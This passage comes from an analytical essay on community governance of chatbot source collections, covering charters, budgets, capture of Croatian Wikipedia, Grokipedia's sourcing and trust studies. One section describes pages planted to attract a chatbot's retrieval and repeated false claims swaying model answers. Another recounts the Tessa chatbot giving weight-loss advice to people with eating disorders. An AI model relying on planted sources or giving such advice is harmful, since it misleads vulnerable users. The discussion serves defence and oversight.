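The rise from 24% to about 50% is weak evidence for community control. The single author's prompt was deliberately opinionated, so almost any milder prompt might have had the same effect. The open version also did about as well as the versions with quotas and vetoes, which suggests those rules didn't cause the rise. And a compromise isn't always better, because partial access can be of little use to a wheelchair user.

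The satisfaction scores are more encouraging. The gap between the average scores of six reviewer groups, such as older people and religious minorities, shrank under the curated rules. But the pilot was small and used one model. The repair times come from 50 invented incidents for each set of rules, so they don't show how quickly real volunteers would respond. *Prompt Commons* is one of the few direct comparisons of governance rules for AI, but it does little to test whether community control improves answers.

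### Who can remove an entry or switch the chatbot off

Reddit's volunteer moderators can hide a post or comment from readers, but they can't edit or permanently delete it, according to MakeUseOf. Hiding a dangerous comment probably keeps it out of Reddit Answers. Moderators have much less power over how the tool uses the comments that remain.

In October 2025, a health worker warned fellow moderators that Reddit Answers was suggesting kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, to people with chronic pain. Moderators complained that they couldn't turn the feature off in their own communities. In response, Reddit stopped displaying such answers beside posts on sensitive topics, but the company decided what to change. Posting a correction wouldn't have helped much, because the tool almost never picked comments that moderators had marked as official, according to the audit by Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan.

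In 2023, moderators made thousands of Reddit communities private to protest against the company's new charges for outside apps. Since 2024, they have needed Reddit's approval to make a public community private. Mushkani proposes protecting a similar form of protest, "prompt strikes", in which authors temporarily withdraw their prompts so that the city notices the drop in quality. For a health chatbot, a strike that removed safety information could hurt patients. A parents' group could instead withhold its reviews of new material and leave urgent entries in place.

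A chatbot for people with eating disorders shows what can happen when nobody outside the operator can stop it. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was closing its telephone helpline while offering a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance. The company that ran the software later added generative AI, which let Tessa give answers that no expert had checked. The company said its contract covered the change, and the charity said nobody had told it.

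In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and posted its advice, which was to count calories and lose weight every week. That advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A charity official publicly dismissed her account at first, but the charity took Tessa offline about a day after her post, once it had seen her screenshots.

Maxwell recognised the danger from her own experience, but she had no seat on any board and no formal way to appeal. Her complaint succeeded through publicity, and a patient with few followers might have waited much longer. Tessa's history also shows that approving the text isn't enough if a supplier can change the software afterwards, so the community needs a say over new models and features as well as new documents.

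Stopping the chatbot should be easier than restarting it. A single reviewer can suspend one entry, but switching off the whole chatbot also removes good answers, so a shutdown could require one clinician or two board members. Turning it back on should require a board vote.

### Who hears appeals

An appeal can come from a contributor whose entry reviewers rejected, a reader who followed bad advice, or someone who recognises herself in another person's story and may never have used the chatbot. The mothers and health workers in the Michigan focus groups wanted to know what would happen after an error. A contact form that sends the appeal back to the original reviewer is a poor answer to that question.

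The panel should exclude anyone who took part in the first decision. For a clinical entry, it should include a clinician from another hospital. It also needs power over the software, because editing documents can't fix the problem when every entry is accurate but the model has turned one mother's experience into general advice.

Mushkani sets a target of 72 hours for appeals. The target is of little use unless the rules also cover what happens when the panel misses it, since a deadline alone wouldn't have made ASHABot's busy nurse-midwives reply. The charter can require a disputed medicine dose to stay suspended until the panel decides, and let a disputed opinion stay up in the meantime. This gives anyone who benefits from a delay less reason to cause one.

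A correction doesn't reach people who have already read the entry. The chatbot could invite users to leave a phone number for corrections to medical answers, but many will prefer to stay anonymous. A public list of corrections would at least let them check.

### Who pays

Wikipedia's text is free to reuse under an open licence, but large AI companies still pay for fast, reliable access to it. In January 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, alongside Google and others. Customers can request the latest version of an article, download a whole language edition that the service updates hourly, or receive edits as they happen.

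The deals also help cover costs that the companies create. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told the news agency AFP in June that AI firms should "pay their fair share" because the servers that handle their millions of requests cost money (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Visits by people had fallen by 8% while visits by bots had grown. Wales said in the same interview that the Foundation had begun to block companies that misbehaved.

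Editors therefore decide what an article may contain, while the Foundation signs the contracts and receives the money. A small project that sold access to its collection could use the contract to keep some control over the answers, for example by requiring the buyer to show review dates and pass on corrections within two days. But a parents' group has far less bargaining power than Wikipedia, and most buyers could probably do without its collection.

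The hospital will often be the only realistic source of money. Even with just one vote, it has power because it can threaten to stop paying after a decision it dislikes. Payment in advance, a long notice period and a reserve fund weaken that threat. Some of the money should go to reviewers, but parents may lose benefits if they earn anything, so the project should ask them before paying.

### A model charter for 500 documents

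The charter below is an invented agreement between the parents' group and the hospital. Nobody has tested it, and a real group should change the numbers after a few months.

Its board has nine members, six of them parents. A quorum is six members, including at least four parents, so parents are always a majority of those present when the board has a quorum. If each member independently attends 80% of the time, 87% of meetings will reach quorum. At 60% attendance, only 42% will. The group should therefore replace members who stop coming.

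The budget uses the earlier estimate for documents of several pages, 1.1 hours of reviewers' time each. Later checks take one person 15 minutes. Everyone earns $30 an hour.

| Cost | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| First review of 500 documents (550 hours) | $16,500 | – |
| Yearly check of 500 documents (125 hours) | – | $3,750 |
| Ten new or revised documents a month (132 hours) | $3,960 | $3,960 |
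| Nine board members, ten meetings, with preparation (270 hours) | $8,100 | $8,100 |
| Monthly check of 20 answers by two parents (80 hours) | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 24 appeals, three people for an hour each (72 hours) | $2,160 | $2,160 |
| Half-time coordinator (960 hours) | $28,800 | $28,800 |
| Childcare, interpreters and travel | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Software and hosting | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Reserve, three months of later running costs | $14,800 | – |
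| Total | $86,720 | $59,170 |

The coordinator accounts for almost half of the later cost. Without one, volunteers would have to chase late reviews and answer complaints, the tasks most likely to go undone.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Contributors keep their copyright and license their text to the parents' group. The group licenses the collection to the hospital for 12 months at a time. |
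| Seats | Contributors elect two parents. The group draws two more by lot from parents who volunteer. Parents who need interpreters choose one, and parents who have had depression after birth choose one. Two clinicians and a hospital manager fill the other seats. |
| Terms | Members serve two years, and no more than two terms in a row. About half the seats change each year. |
| Quorum and votes | Six members, including four parents. A majority of those present decides ordinary matters. Changes to the charter or vetting criteria need six votes. |
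| Binding decisions | The hospital carries out each decision within five working days. |
| Clinical facts | A clinician must approve them. The board can ask for a second opinion from another hospital but can't approve them itself. |
| Minority experience | Parents in a smaller group decide on entries about their own situation, except for clinical facts. |
| Software | The board approves any new model, feature or instruction after a test with 50 questions. |
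| Suspension | Any reviewer can suspend an entry at once. A clinician or two board members can switch off the chatbot, and only a board vote can restart it. |
| Deadlines | The coordinator acknowledges a report within two working days, and reviewers decide within 14 days. If someone could come to harm, a reviewer responds within 24 hours. |
| Appeals | Three people who took no part in the decision reply with reasons within 30 days, or within 72 hours if someone could come to harm. Disputed medical advice stays suspended until then. |
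| Money | The hospital pays each quarter in advance and gives six months' notice before it stops. |
| A contributor leaves | The coordinator removes her text from the chatbot within two working days and deletes stored copies within 30. |
| The group leaves | It gives 90 days' notice, or 14 if the hospital refuses to carry out a decision. It takes the documents and review records with it, and the hospital deletes its copies. |

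## How community curation fails and how to notice

A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for about nine years, even though it had the same founding principles as every other language edition and its editors could complain to the wider Wikipedia community. The parents' charter could fail in the same way. A collection can also fail because its owner changes the sources, outsiders slip in false or machine-written text, or volunteers gradually leave.

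### Capture: the Croatian Wikipedia

Capture means that a small or outside group gains lasting control of a community's decisions. This happened at Croatian Wikipedia, where from at least 2011 to 2020 a few administrators introduced far-right bias and disinformation and blocked editors who objected. From 2017 to 2020, for example, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran during the Second World War, called the site a "collection and labor camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave deniers' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'.

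For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024) interviewed 15 people to find out how this happened, including editors from the Serbian edition, which faced similar threats but largely escaped capture. The Croatian founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, the new group's leader was practically the only active "bureaucrat", a role with the power to appoint and remove administrators. People could then advance only through personal ties to the core group, which settled decisions in private chats and presented them on the site as agreed.

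The group also gave two allies the role of checkuser, which let them see technical data that can reveal whether one person is running several accounts. One interviewee said a checkuser later fabricated such data to protect a leading administrator during an abuse investigation.

In the Serbian edition's early days, by contrast, one of its founders made anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This produced a larger and more varied leadership, which would have been harder for a small group to replace.

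Size alone doesn't explain the difference. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions each had about 40 active editors a month, compared with 181 for the Croatian edition, yet neither was captured. Kharazian and colleagues think they were less valuable targets, because the Bosnian edition had fewer readers and the Serbo-Croatian edition had few readers who cared about a national story. By this reasoning, the parents' collection becomes a more tempting target as more people use the chatbot. But the interviews took place in 2022, when everyone knew the outcome, and four editions are too few to show how much each cause mattered.

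Editors of Croatian Wikipedia had complained for years. They and others held at least three public discussions on Meta, the site where Wikipedia's communities deal with shared business. By 2020, many of the administrators had lost their positions, largely because of volunteers' efforts. The Wikimedia Foundation banned one and published an assessment in 2021 that described the group as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The assessment also concluded that the Meta discussions had evidently failed and that editors had no adequate alternative, according to The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper.

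Two signs of failure were visible from outside: editors took their complaints elsewhere, and articles conflicted with those in other languages. Once a year, a parents' group could compare its page on formula feeding with another county's. It could also let any regular contributor become a reviewer and allow a national parents' group to call new elections. But regular contributions are much easier to fake now that AI can write a month of decent edits, and a national group may misunderstand local conditions or be captured itself.

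### Control by an owner: Grokipedia

An encyclopedia's owner can change its sources without persuading any editors. Elon Musk launched the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia in October 2025, and *What did Elon change?* compared nearly all of its 885,279 articles with English Wikipedia's. Much of the text came from Wikipedia, and 56% of the articles carried a notice acknowledging this, but the sources differed more than the text did.

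| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sources they have blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 on an outside scale | 27.4% | 21.3% |

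The first four rows measure how far Grokipedia departs from Wikipedia editors' judgments of sources. Wikipedia is bound to do well on them because its editors discourage or remove sources they have rated badly. Someone who considers the ratings biased could see the fall from 12.7% to 7.7% as an improvement.

A journal that nobody disputes may also have no rating. Grokipedia's 100 most cited sites include 19 academic sources, compared with two for Wikipedia, so some of the fall may come from citing journals instead of newspapers. The article figures also exaggerate the gap because Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one.

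The last row shows the same pattern using a scale that combines several expert ratings of news sites. The lowest-rated sites, scoring 0.2 or less, made up three times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, though still only 0.03%. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to Wikipedia's own preferences, although the experts may share some of its editors' assumptions. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

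Neither scale measures whether the articles are accurate. One of the two researchers also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise. The figures describe Grokipedia only in its first week.

A telling sign of owner control is a change in sources that no recorded decision explains. Grokipedia showed a public log of its edits only on articles that acknowledged Wikipedia. Of the articles without that acknowledgment, 11.7% cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of Wikipedia's versions.

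For the parents' group, the owner could be the hospital or its software supplier. The group could save a list of the sources the chatbot cites each month and, after any change to the software, compare it with the next month's list. This takes little work if the supplier provides the data, so the contract should require the supplier to do so.

### Planted pages

Someone who wants to influence a chatbot can write a page to attract its search software instead of human readers. A false page can rank well if its text resembles likely questions. Repeating a false claim on several pages can also influence the model's answers, as it did in tests by Schuster and colleagues.

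Promoters of a person, product or cause once had to work hard to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone. Sage Ross told a Wiki Education panel that AI has removed that barrier. The likely equivalent for the parents' group is an entry that praises one private lactation consultant and cites three web pages, all written by that consultant.

Reviewers can look for new sources that make the same claim in similar words without naming an origin, or for a business that suddenly appears in many answers. They should count the people who could know a fact first-hand, not the pages that repeat it. Phoning a clinic to check a claim is quick, but this rule may make a small service with only one web page look suspicious, even though the collection exists to include services like it.

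A chatbot loses the protection of these checks whenever it falls back on open web search.

### Machine-written submissions

A contributor can also add bad text with good intentions. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Two years earlier, Brooks and Eggert (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, found that detectors flagged over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles. They had set the detectors to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The true share $p$ therefore depends on $s$, the share of AI-written articles that a detector catches:

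$$p=\frac{0.05-0.01}{s-0.01}$$

If a detector catches all of them, $p$ is 4%. If it catches 70%, $p$ is about 5.8%.

Wiki Education, which trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, reviewed the new articles from its programmes that a detector had flagged as AI-written. These were 178 of the 3,078 created since 2022, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the claims. Only 7% cited invented sources, which the staff had expected to find. The review took about half of the staff a month.

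Volunteers on WikiProject AI Cleanup, founded in 2023, also find real sources that don't support the article citing them. One article on a beetle cited genuine German and French publications, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports that Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the project, told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2026 that volunteers now look for stock phrases, check editing histories and check whether citations support the text.

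404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that Wikipedia's administrators can now quickly delete AI-generated articles that meet certain criteria. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough by itself to qualify an article for speedy deletion.

Telling contributors to check the AI's work may not be enough either. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes an organisation that told its paid translators to paste articles into chatbots. In its instructions for improving an article's opening section, the organisation warned them not to change the content without checking it.

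When a detector flags text in a live article as AI-generated, Wiki Education staff now remove it and ask the writer to quote the source paragraph behind each claim. The share of student content that the detector flags has fallen to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). But the organisation can't measure how much AI text the detector misses, so some students may have become better at disguising it.

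A parents' group could ask contributors to include the supporting passage with every entry based on a document. This puts most of the work on the contributor, who should have just read the document. The group shouldn't require a passage for personal accounts or local facts, because many of them have no supporting document.

Machine-written text can also enter through the sources a community cites. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that volunteers found over 30,000 Wikipedia references to 2,187 French-language news sites written largely by AI. The French technology publication Next (2025), which tracks such sites, had identified 8,900 by December 2025 and about 20,000 by November 2026. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

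Many readers and editors probably don't recognise AI-generated news sites. Nearly 40% of French people now visit them, according to *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (GESTE, Médiamétrie et Next, 2026). A reference to one gives the reader little reason to believe a statement, though the statement may still be true.

Wikimedia France and Next have started a joint clean-up, and volunteers aim to deal with 31 sites in December. At that rate, clearing all 2,187 would take almost six years. The volunteers can save time by starting with the most cited sites, but the partners' plan to block new references from such sites will probably matter more. The parents' group can avoid a similar backlog by checking who runs a website before accepting any documents from it.

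### Neglect

A collection can become outdated without anyone attacking it. Suppose 3% of the parents' local facts change each month because clinics move and consultants retire. If nobody updates the entries, about 31% will be wrong after a year ($1-0.97^{12}\approx0.31$), and the chatbot will repeat them as fluently as when they were correct.

Losing volunteers also makes it harder to keep the rest. By the earlier estimate, checking 200 local facts a month takes 22 volunteers who give four hours each. If 5% of the volunteers leave each month and nobody joins, 12 will remain after a year. Each would then need to give more than seven hours a month, which would probably lead some of them to quit too.

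Chatbots can make replacement editors harder to find, because fewer readers visit the source and go on to edit it. *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation presented a strategy to counter this at Wikimania, the Wikimedia movement's annual conference.

AI can also disrupt how new volunteers learn. For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models for their edits. Newcomers traditionally start with small tasks and gradually pick up the community's rules. With a model they can attempt a whole article at once, but they have to judge whether it follows rules they haven't learned. Other editors often reject the result. Experienced editors used the same tools to take on a wider range of work. We can't tell from the interviews how many newcomers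 gave up.

Overdue reviews are the easiest sign of neglect to spot. A fall in reported errors could mean that the entries have improved or that nobody is looking at them. The chatbot could ask parents whether a clinic it suggested answered, and new volunteers could start with one phone call. Someone still has to train the volunteers, though, and tired parents may ignore the question. If the group can't find enough people, it should remove entries it can't maintain, because 200 current entries are more useful than 500 unchecked ones, even if the chatbot then answers fewer questions.

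### Outside pressure

A complaint about a collection doesn't by itself show that curation has failed, though the critics may be right. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes the charge by Musk, Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger and Republican lawmakers that the site has a left-wing, "academic" bias. Such a bias could arise even if editors are honest, because Wikipedia gives more weight to scholarly work than to tabloids. If scholars in a field lean one way, Wikipedia's articles on it will tend to lean the same way.

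Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, defends this preference by pointing out that a peer-reviewed medical paper should count for more than a tabloid's claim. That is a good answer for medicine but a less complete one for political subjects, where people may agree on many facts and still dispute which words to use.

Wales made a similar complaint in November 2025, when he criticised the article "Gaza genocide" for stating in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. He suggested writing instead that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description. Many editors were angry, partly because they had already spent a long time weighing the evidence. One told him to "show your homework". Wales has no special editorial powers, so he had to persuade them.

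Pressure on volunteers is more dangerous, because it can change a collection even if no volunteer changes their mind. In August 2025, Republicans on the US House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into organised manipulation of Wikipedia. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation for information that included identifying details of editors whom Wikipedia's arbitration committee had disciplined. The Croatian case shows that organised manipulation is reasonable to investigate, but volunteers who think a government might learn their names may avoid disputed subjects. Wilmot writes that the Trump administration has joined several authoritarian governments in attacking Wikipedia.

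In a parents' group, a clinic might pressure a reviewer by threatening to sue over a negative account of the clinic. Warning signs would be reviewers who stop taking items on one subject, or an entry that disappears after a complaint although the record shows no new evidence. The group can keep reviewers' names private and log every outside request to change an entry.

Anonymity makes capture harder to detect, because three anonymous reviewers could be close friends or even one person. A trusted outsider could hold the list of names and confirm that the reviewers are independent, although a court could order that person to hand over the list.

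### Reading a quarter's figures

The parents' group can watch for most of these problems with a few counts from its review records and the chatbot's logs. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the five most active reviewers | 88 of 160 (55%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Median time since a document's last review | 6 months | 7 months |
| Documents past their expiry date | 20 of 500 (4%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
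| Decisions later reversed | 8 of 160 (5%) | 2 of 160 (1%) |
| Unanswered questions in English | 450 of 3,000 (15%) | 450 of 3,000 (15%) |
| Unanswered questions in other languages | 50 of 200 (25%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Appeals upheld | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The five busiest reviewers made 32 more decisions than last quarter, and everyone else made 32 fewer. Either the five are filling in for people who left, or they are pushing people out. The number of overdue documents tripled while the median document age rose by only a month, so a group that tracked only the median would have missed most of the problem.

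Reversals may have dropped because the people who used to challenge decisions have left, rather than because decisions improved. Reviewers usually reverse a decision only after somebody challenges it. There are too few appeals to tell which explanation is right. If the panel normally upholds one appeal in three, it would uphold none out of six about 9% of the time.

The overall share of unanswered questions rose only from 15.6% to 16.6%, even though the share for parents who use other languages rose sharply. The coordinator should read those 80 questions before asking for new documents, since some may have gone unanswered because of translation errors like those in ASHABot's pilot.

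Next, the coordinator should ask the reviewers who stopped reviewing why they stopped. If they were tired, the group needs more reviewers or money to pay them. If they felt shut out, the board should pause new appointments and ask the national group to investigate.

In either case, someone outside the group should take a random sample of 20 of the five reviewers' cases and decide them again without seeing the original decisions. If one decision in ten is bad, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one bad decision. At ten minutes per case, this takes a little over three hours. The same person should also recalculate the table from the raw records, because reviewers who have taken control of a project can falsify its figures, as the Croatian checkuser reportedly did.

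## What has been measured about trust and fairness

A parents' group can learn from its own records that reviews are late or that some questions go unanswered. But it has to ask people and check answers to find out whether parents trust the chatbot, whether they should, and whether it serves some of them worse than others. Few researchers have done this for a community-curated collection. The most relevant studies are small, and the large experiments come from social media.

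### Five outcomes to keep apart

| Outcome | How a parents' group could measure it |
|---|---|
| Answer quality | Reviewers score answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them |
| Felt trust | Users rate how much they trust the chatbot |
| Well-placed trust | The share of right answers that users accept, minus the share of wrong answers that they accept |
| Perceived legitimacy | Users who dislike a decision judge whether the right people made it |
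| Equal quality | Reviewers count wrong and missing answers separately for each group of users |

A chatbot can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. For example, people can distrust a chatbot whose answers are nearly all correct.

Higher trust can also do harm. Suppose the parents' chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and users act on 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The group then adds a "chosen by parents" badge, which raises those rates to 70% and 50%. A survey would probably find higher trust, but well-placed trust, the gap between the two rates, has fallen from 30 points to 20. Users now act on eight more right answers and four more wrong ones, so the badge does more harm than good if acting on a wrong answer hurts more than twice as much as acting on a right one helps. The students' high ratings of ChatCommunity are evidence only of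 felt trust.

Equal quality is hard to summarise in one number. Suppose 10% of answers to parents who use English are wrong, and 25% of answers to other parents. After the community adds documents, the figures fall to 5% and 20%. The gap is still 15 points, but the error rate for other parents has risen from 2.5 times to four times the rate for parents who use English. A gap can also close because answers for the better-served parents got worse. It is safer to publish both error rates and the share of questions the chatbot declined to answer for each group.

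### Queerbot in Taiwan

In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) worked with LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan to build Queerbot, a chatbot that helps users make sense of hostile social media posts and reply if they want to. Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage in 2019, but many there still disapprove of it. The researchers drew on Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice and wanted people to have the right words and stories when they meet hostility.

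The researchers first interviewed ten people. Eight said that when they saw an upsetting post, they looked in the comments for someone who had already rebutted it. This often failed. An asexual participant said that supportive comments hardly exist outside asexual people's own communities.

Eight people, including two of the interviewees, then took part in three design workshops. They wanted a chatbot that would treat identity as something that changes and show users what it had recorded about them. The resulting prototype has four modes:

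- Getting-to-know-you mode asks the user questions and adds to a list of what the chatbot knows about them, which the user can correct.
- Support mode acknowledges a hurtful experience, describes similar experiences that other users have shared, and suggests communities, books and films.
- Discussion mode puts a post in context, using gender theory and articles by local LGBTQ+ writers.
- Ally mode drafts several possible replies to a hostile or ill-informed post.

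Before the test sessions, participants sent the researchers journal entries, old posts and community resources that had helped them. The researchers loaded these into the system alongside academic texts. Other users could see a summary of someone's experience only if that person agreed. The design goals included vetting and governance by the community, but the researchers addressed these goals by including the contributed material, so members added to the collection but did not govern it.

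Eleven new participants tested Queerbot in five sessions of two or three people. They pasted discriminatory or confusing posts into it and discussed the replies. One man said he felt reassured to learn that somebody had already taken the path he wanted. Another found the chatbot's comfort "a little hollow compared to real people" and, like several others, got more from being pointed to real people's experiences.

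One participant said they trusted Queerbot because "it's built with queer people in mind" and because its sources supported diversity. These reasons are understandable, but they apply equally to the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Another participant pointed out that someone who is still questioning their identity can't realistically fact-check a chatbot, so the people who could benefit most from Queerbot may be the least able to notice its mistakes.

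Participants also feared that hostile people could get into a community-run system and turn it against its users. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that the collection could make common experiences easier to find and rarer ones less visible. An asexual user might then have the same trouble with Queerbot as with comment sections.

The researchers didn't compare Queerbot with an ordinary chatbot or follow anyone using it in daily life. Most participants were university students in northern Taiwan. The version participants tested also contained material they had supplied, so it probably suited them better than it would suit other people. The study gives good reasons why people might trust such a chatbot, but it can't show how much community curation adds to that trust.

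### PeerCoPilot in New Jersey

Mo, Raman and colleagues (2025) did make a comparison in *PeerCoPilot*. They worked with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, a mental health organisation run by people who have had mental health or addiction problems. Its staff, called peer providers, help the people who use its services find housing, work, benefits and emotional support.

PeerCoPilot is a chatbot for peer providers. It searches a database of more than 1,300 local resources, all vetted by peer providers, for those that fit a person's situation. To check whether someone qualifies for a government benefit, it uses formulas that the researchers wrote by hand from official rules instead of relying on the language model. It also suggests goals and follow-up questions.

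Nine peer providers and six service users tried PeerCoPilot and plain GPT-4o mini for ten minutes each, in random order. Both had the same interface, and participants knew them only as "Option A" and "Option B", so a preference couldn't come from loyalty to the organisation or its list.

Four of the nine peer providers thought PeerCoPilot gave better resources, and one thought the baseline did. If the other four had no preference, this result is weak, because five people choosing at random would split at least four to one, in one direction or the other, 37.5% of the time. Six of the nine preferred PeerCoPilot's goals and its follow-up questions, but those came from instructions to the model, not from the database.

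The researchers also compared the resources that each tool recommended in two invented cases, one about health and one about housing:

| | PeerCoPilot | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Resources with correct contact details | 100% | 56% |
| Resources with a bad link | 0% | 11% |
| Resources that peer providers had verified | 92% | 48% |
| How specific the resources were, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Usefulness in the health case, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
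| Usefulness in the housing case, out of 5 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

A high verified share is expected from a tool that searches a verified database. The 48% is more surprising, because nearly half of what a general model suggested was already on the peer providers' list. Two experts in peer support scored usefulness and preferred the baseline on housing. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the database, which had fewer entries on housing than on health.

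All the service users supported peer providers' use of PeerCoPilot, but they tended to prefer the baseline because it was simpler. Some took part through a translator, and the researchers warn against reading much into this result. It is still a reason to test a collection with the people it is meant to help as well as with those who vetted it.

PeerCoPilot's advantages can't be credited to peer curation, because the baseline had no collection at all. A list compiled by social workers might have produced the same contact details.

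### What a wrong answer costs the person who passes it on

In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) asked 16 peer specialists and 10 service users at the same organisation how they thought such a tool would affect their relationships. They held nine small workshops and two individual interviews, using comic strips to show how a chatbot might fit into a support session. The results are predictions, and none of the service users had used generative AI in peer support before.

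The peer specialists thought they would be blamed for the chatbot's mistakes. One said that a ridiculous answer "will a hundred percent lessen the trust" between a peer specialist and the person they are helping. Peer specialists rely on people believing that someone in that role understands their situation, and a single thoughtless recommendation can damage that belief, whereas a doctor who passes on a bad suggestion still has a medical degree.

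Many of the bad answers participants described would be factually correct. A chatbot might recommend a real service in a town with no bus connection, or tell someone with nowhere to sleep that adults need eight hours of sleep a night. These organisations avoid the word "patient", and participants also worried that clinical terms could drive people away.

If doulas use the county's chatbot with new mothers, a bad answer could damage the mothers' trust in the doula. A survey about trust in the chatbot would miss this, so the parents' group should also ask mothers who got a bad answer whether they still trust their doula.

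Participants wanted peer specialists and service users to test the tool before launch and audit it regularly after that. Peng and colleagues call this "lived-experience-in-the-loop". Participants also wanted managers to update the resource library on a schedule, with a name attached to every entry. Some suggested that peer specialists use the chatbot only between meetings, so that it doesn't distract them from the person in the room. This would protect the relationship but slow down urgent requests.

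### People who stay away

Satisfaction surveys usually reach only the people who use a chatbot. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people in August and September 2026, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about why they do or don't ask chatbots for advice on health and relationships.

Of the LGBTQ+ respondents, 60% felt positive about chatbots, but only 33.3% of the 21 transgender respondents did, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ respondents. A project that reported a single figure for "the LGBTQ+ community" would overlook the people who trusted chatbots least, and a survey of current users might not reach them at all.

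LGBTQ+ respondents were also less likely than others to have used a chatbot in the 15 situations the survey described, by an average of 8.5 percentage points. This estimate is very uncertain (95% interval: 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely), partly because the comparison group had only 13 people. All respondents came from a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people.

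Some LGBTQ+ respondents turned to chatbots because they expected more prejudice from the people around them. One, who lived in a rural and religious area, preferred to ask "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot". This kind of trust comes from comparing the chatbot with the people nearby, so it can exist even if the chatbot is inaccurate or biased.

Other respondents had objections that better sources wouldn't address. A transgender man feared that the government might use chatbots to track people like him. Even if a community chooses every document in a collection, the user's question may still go to an AI company's servers. A few respondents rejected AI altogether. For people who won't use a chatbot, a parents' group could publish the same collection as a web page or leaflet. Hobbs and colleagues recommend connecting chatbots to sources that communities maintain, which is plausible but goes beyond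 what their survey tested.

### Whether a community's name raises trust

Community Notes has allowed researchers to run much larger experiments. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw only the posts. The second saw a short flag from expert fact-checkers on each misleading post, the third saw the same kind of flag from community fact-checkers, and the fourth saw a community note explaining what was wrong.

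| Correction | Trust in the correction (0 to 1) | Increase in how misleading people judged the misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 0.59 | 7.1 points |
| Community flag | 0.57 | 6.0 points |
| Community note with an explanation | 0.63 | 9.6 points |

The two flags differed only in who had checked the post, and people trusted the experts slightly more. Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that the notes did better mainly because they gave an explanation. But the experiment had no notes written by experts, so an expert's explanation might have done even better. Trust in the notes also varied with politics, from 0.58 among supporters of Donald Trump to 0.68 among supporters of Joe Biden.

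The experiment measured trust only in corrections that were warranted. Every correction was attached to a misleading post, and the notes were real notes that X users across political divides had already rated helpful. A confident explanation might raise trust in a wrong note just as much.

The lesson that applies best to a chatbot is to give reasons. "A parent volunteer called on two weekdays, and someone answered" will probably earn more trust than a badge saying "approved by parents", and it gives readers something to check. The effect may not be the same size, since a parent asking about a clinic has less reason to suspect a political motive than a voter reading about an election.

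### Who people think should decide

Legitimacy matters most when a decision goes against someone. A mother may think the panel was wrong to leave out her story and still accept that it had the right to decide. Researchers have studied legitimacy mainly by asking who should remove posts from social media.

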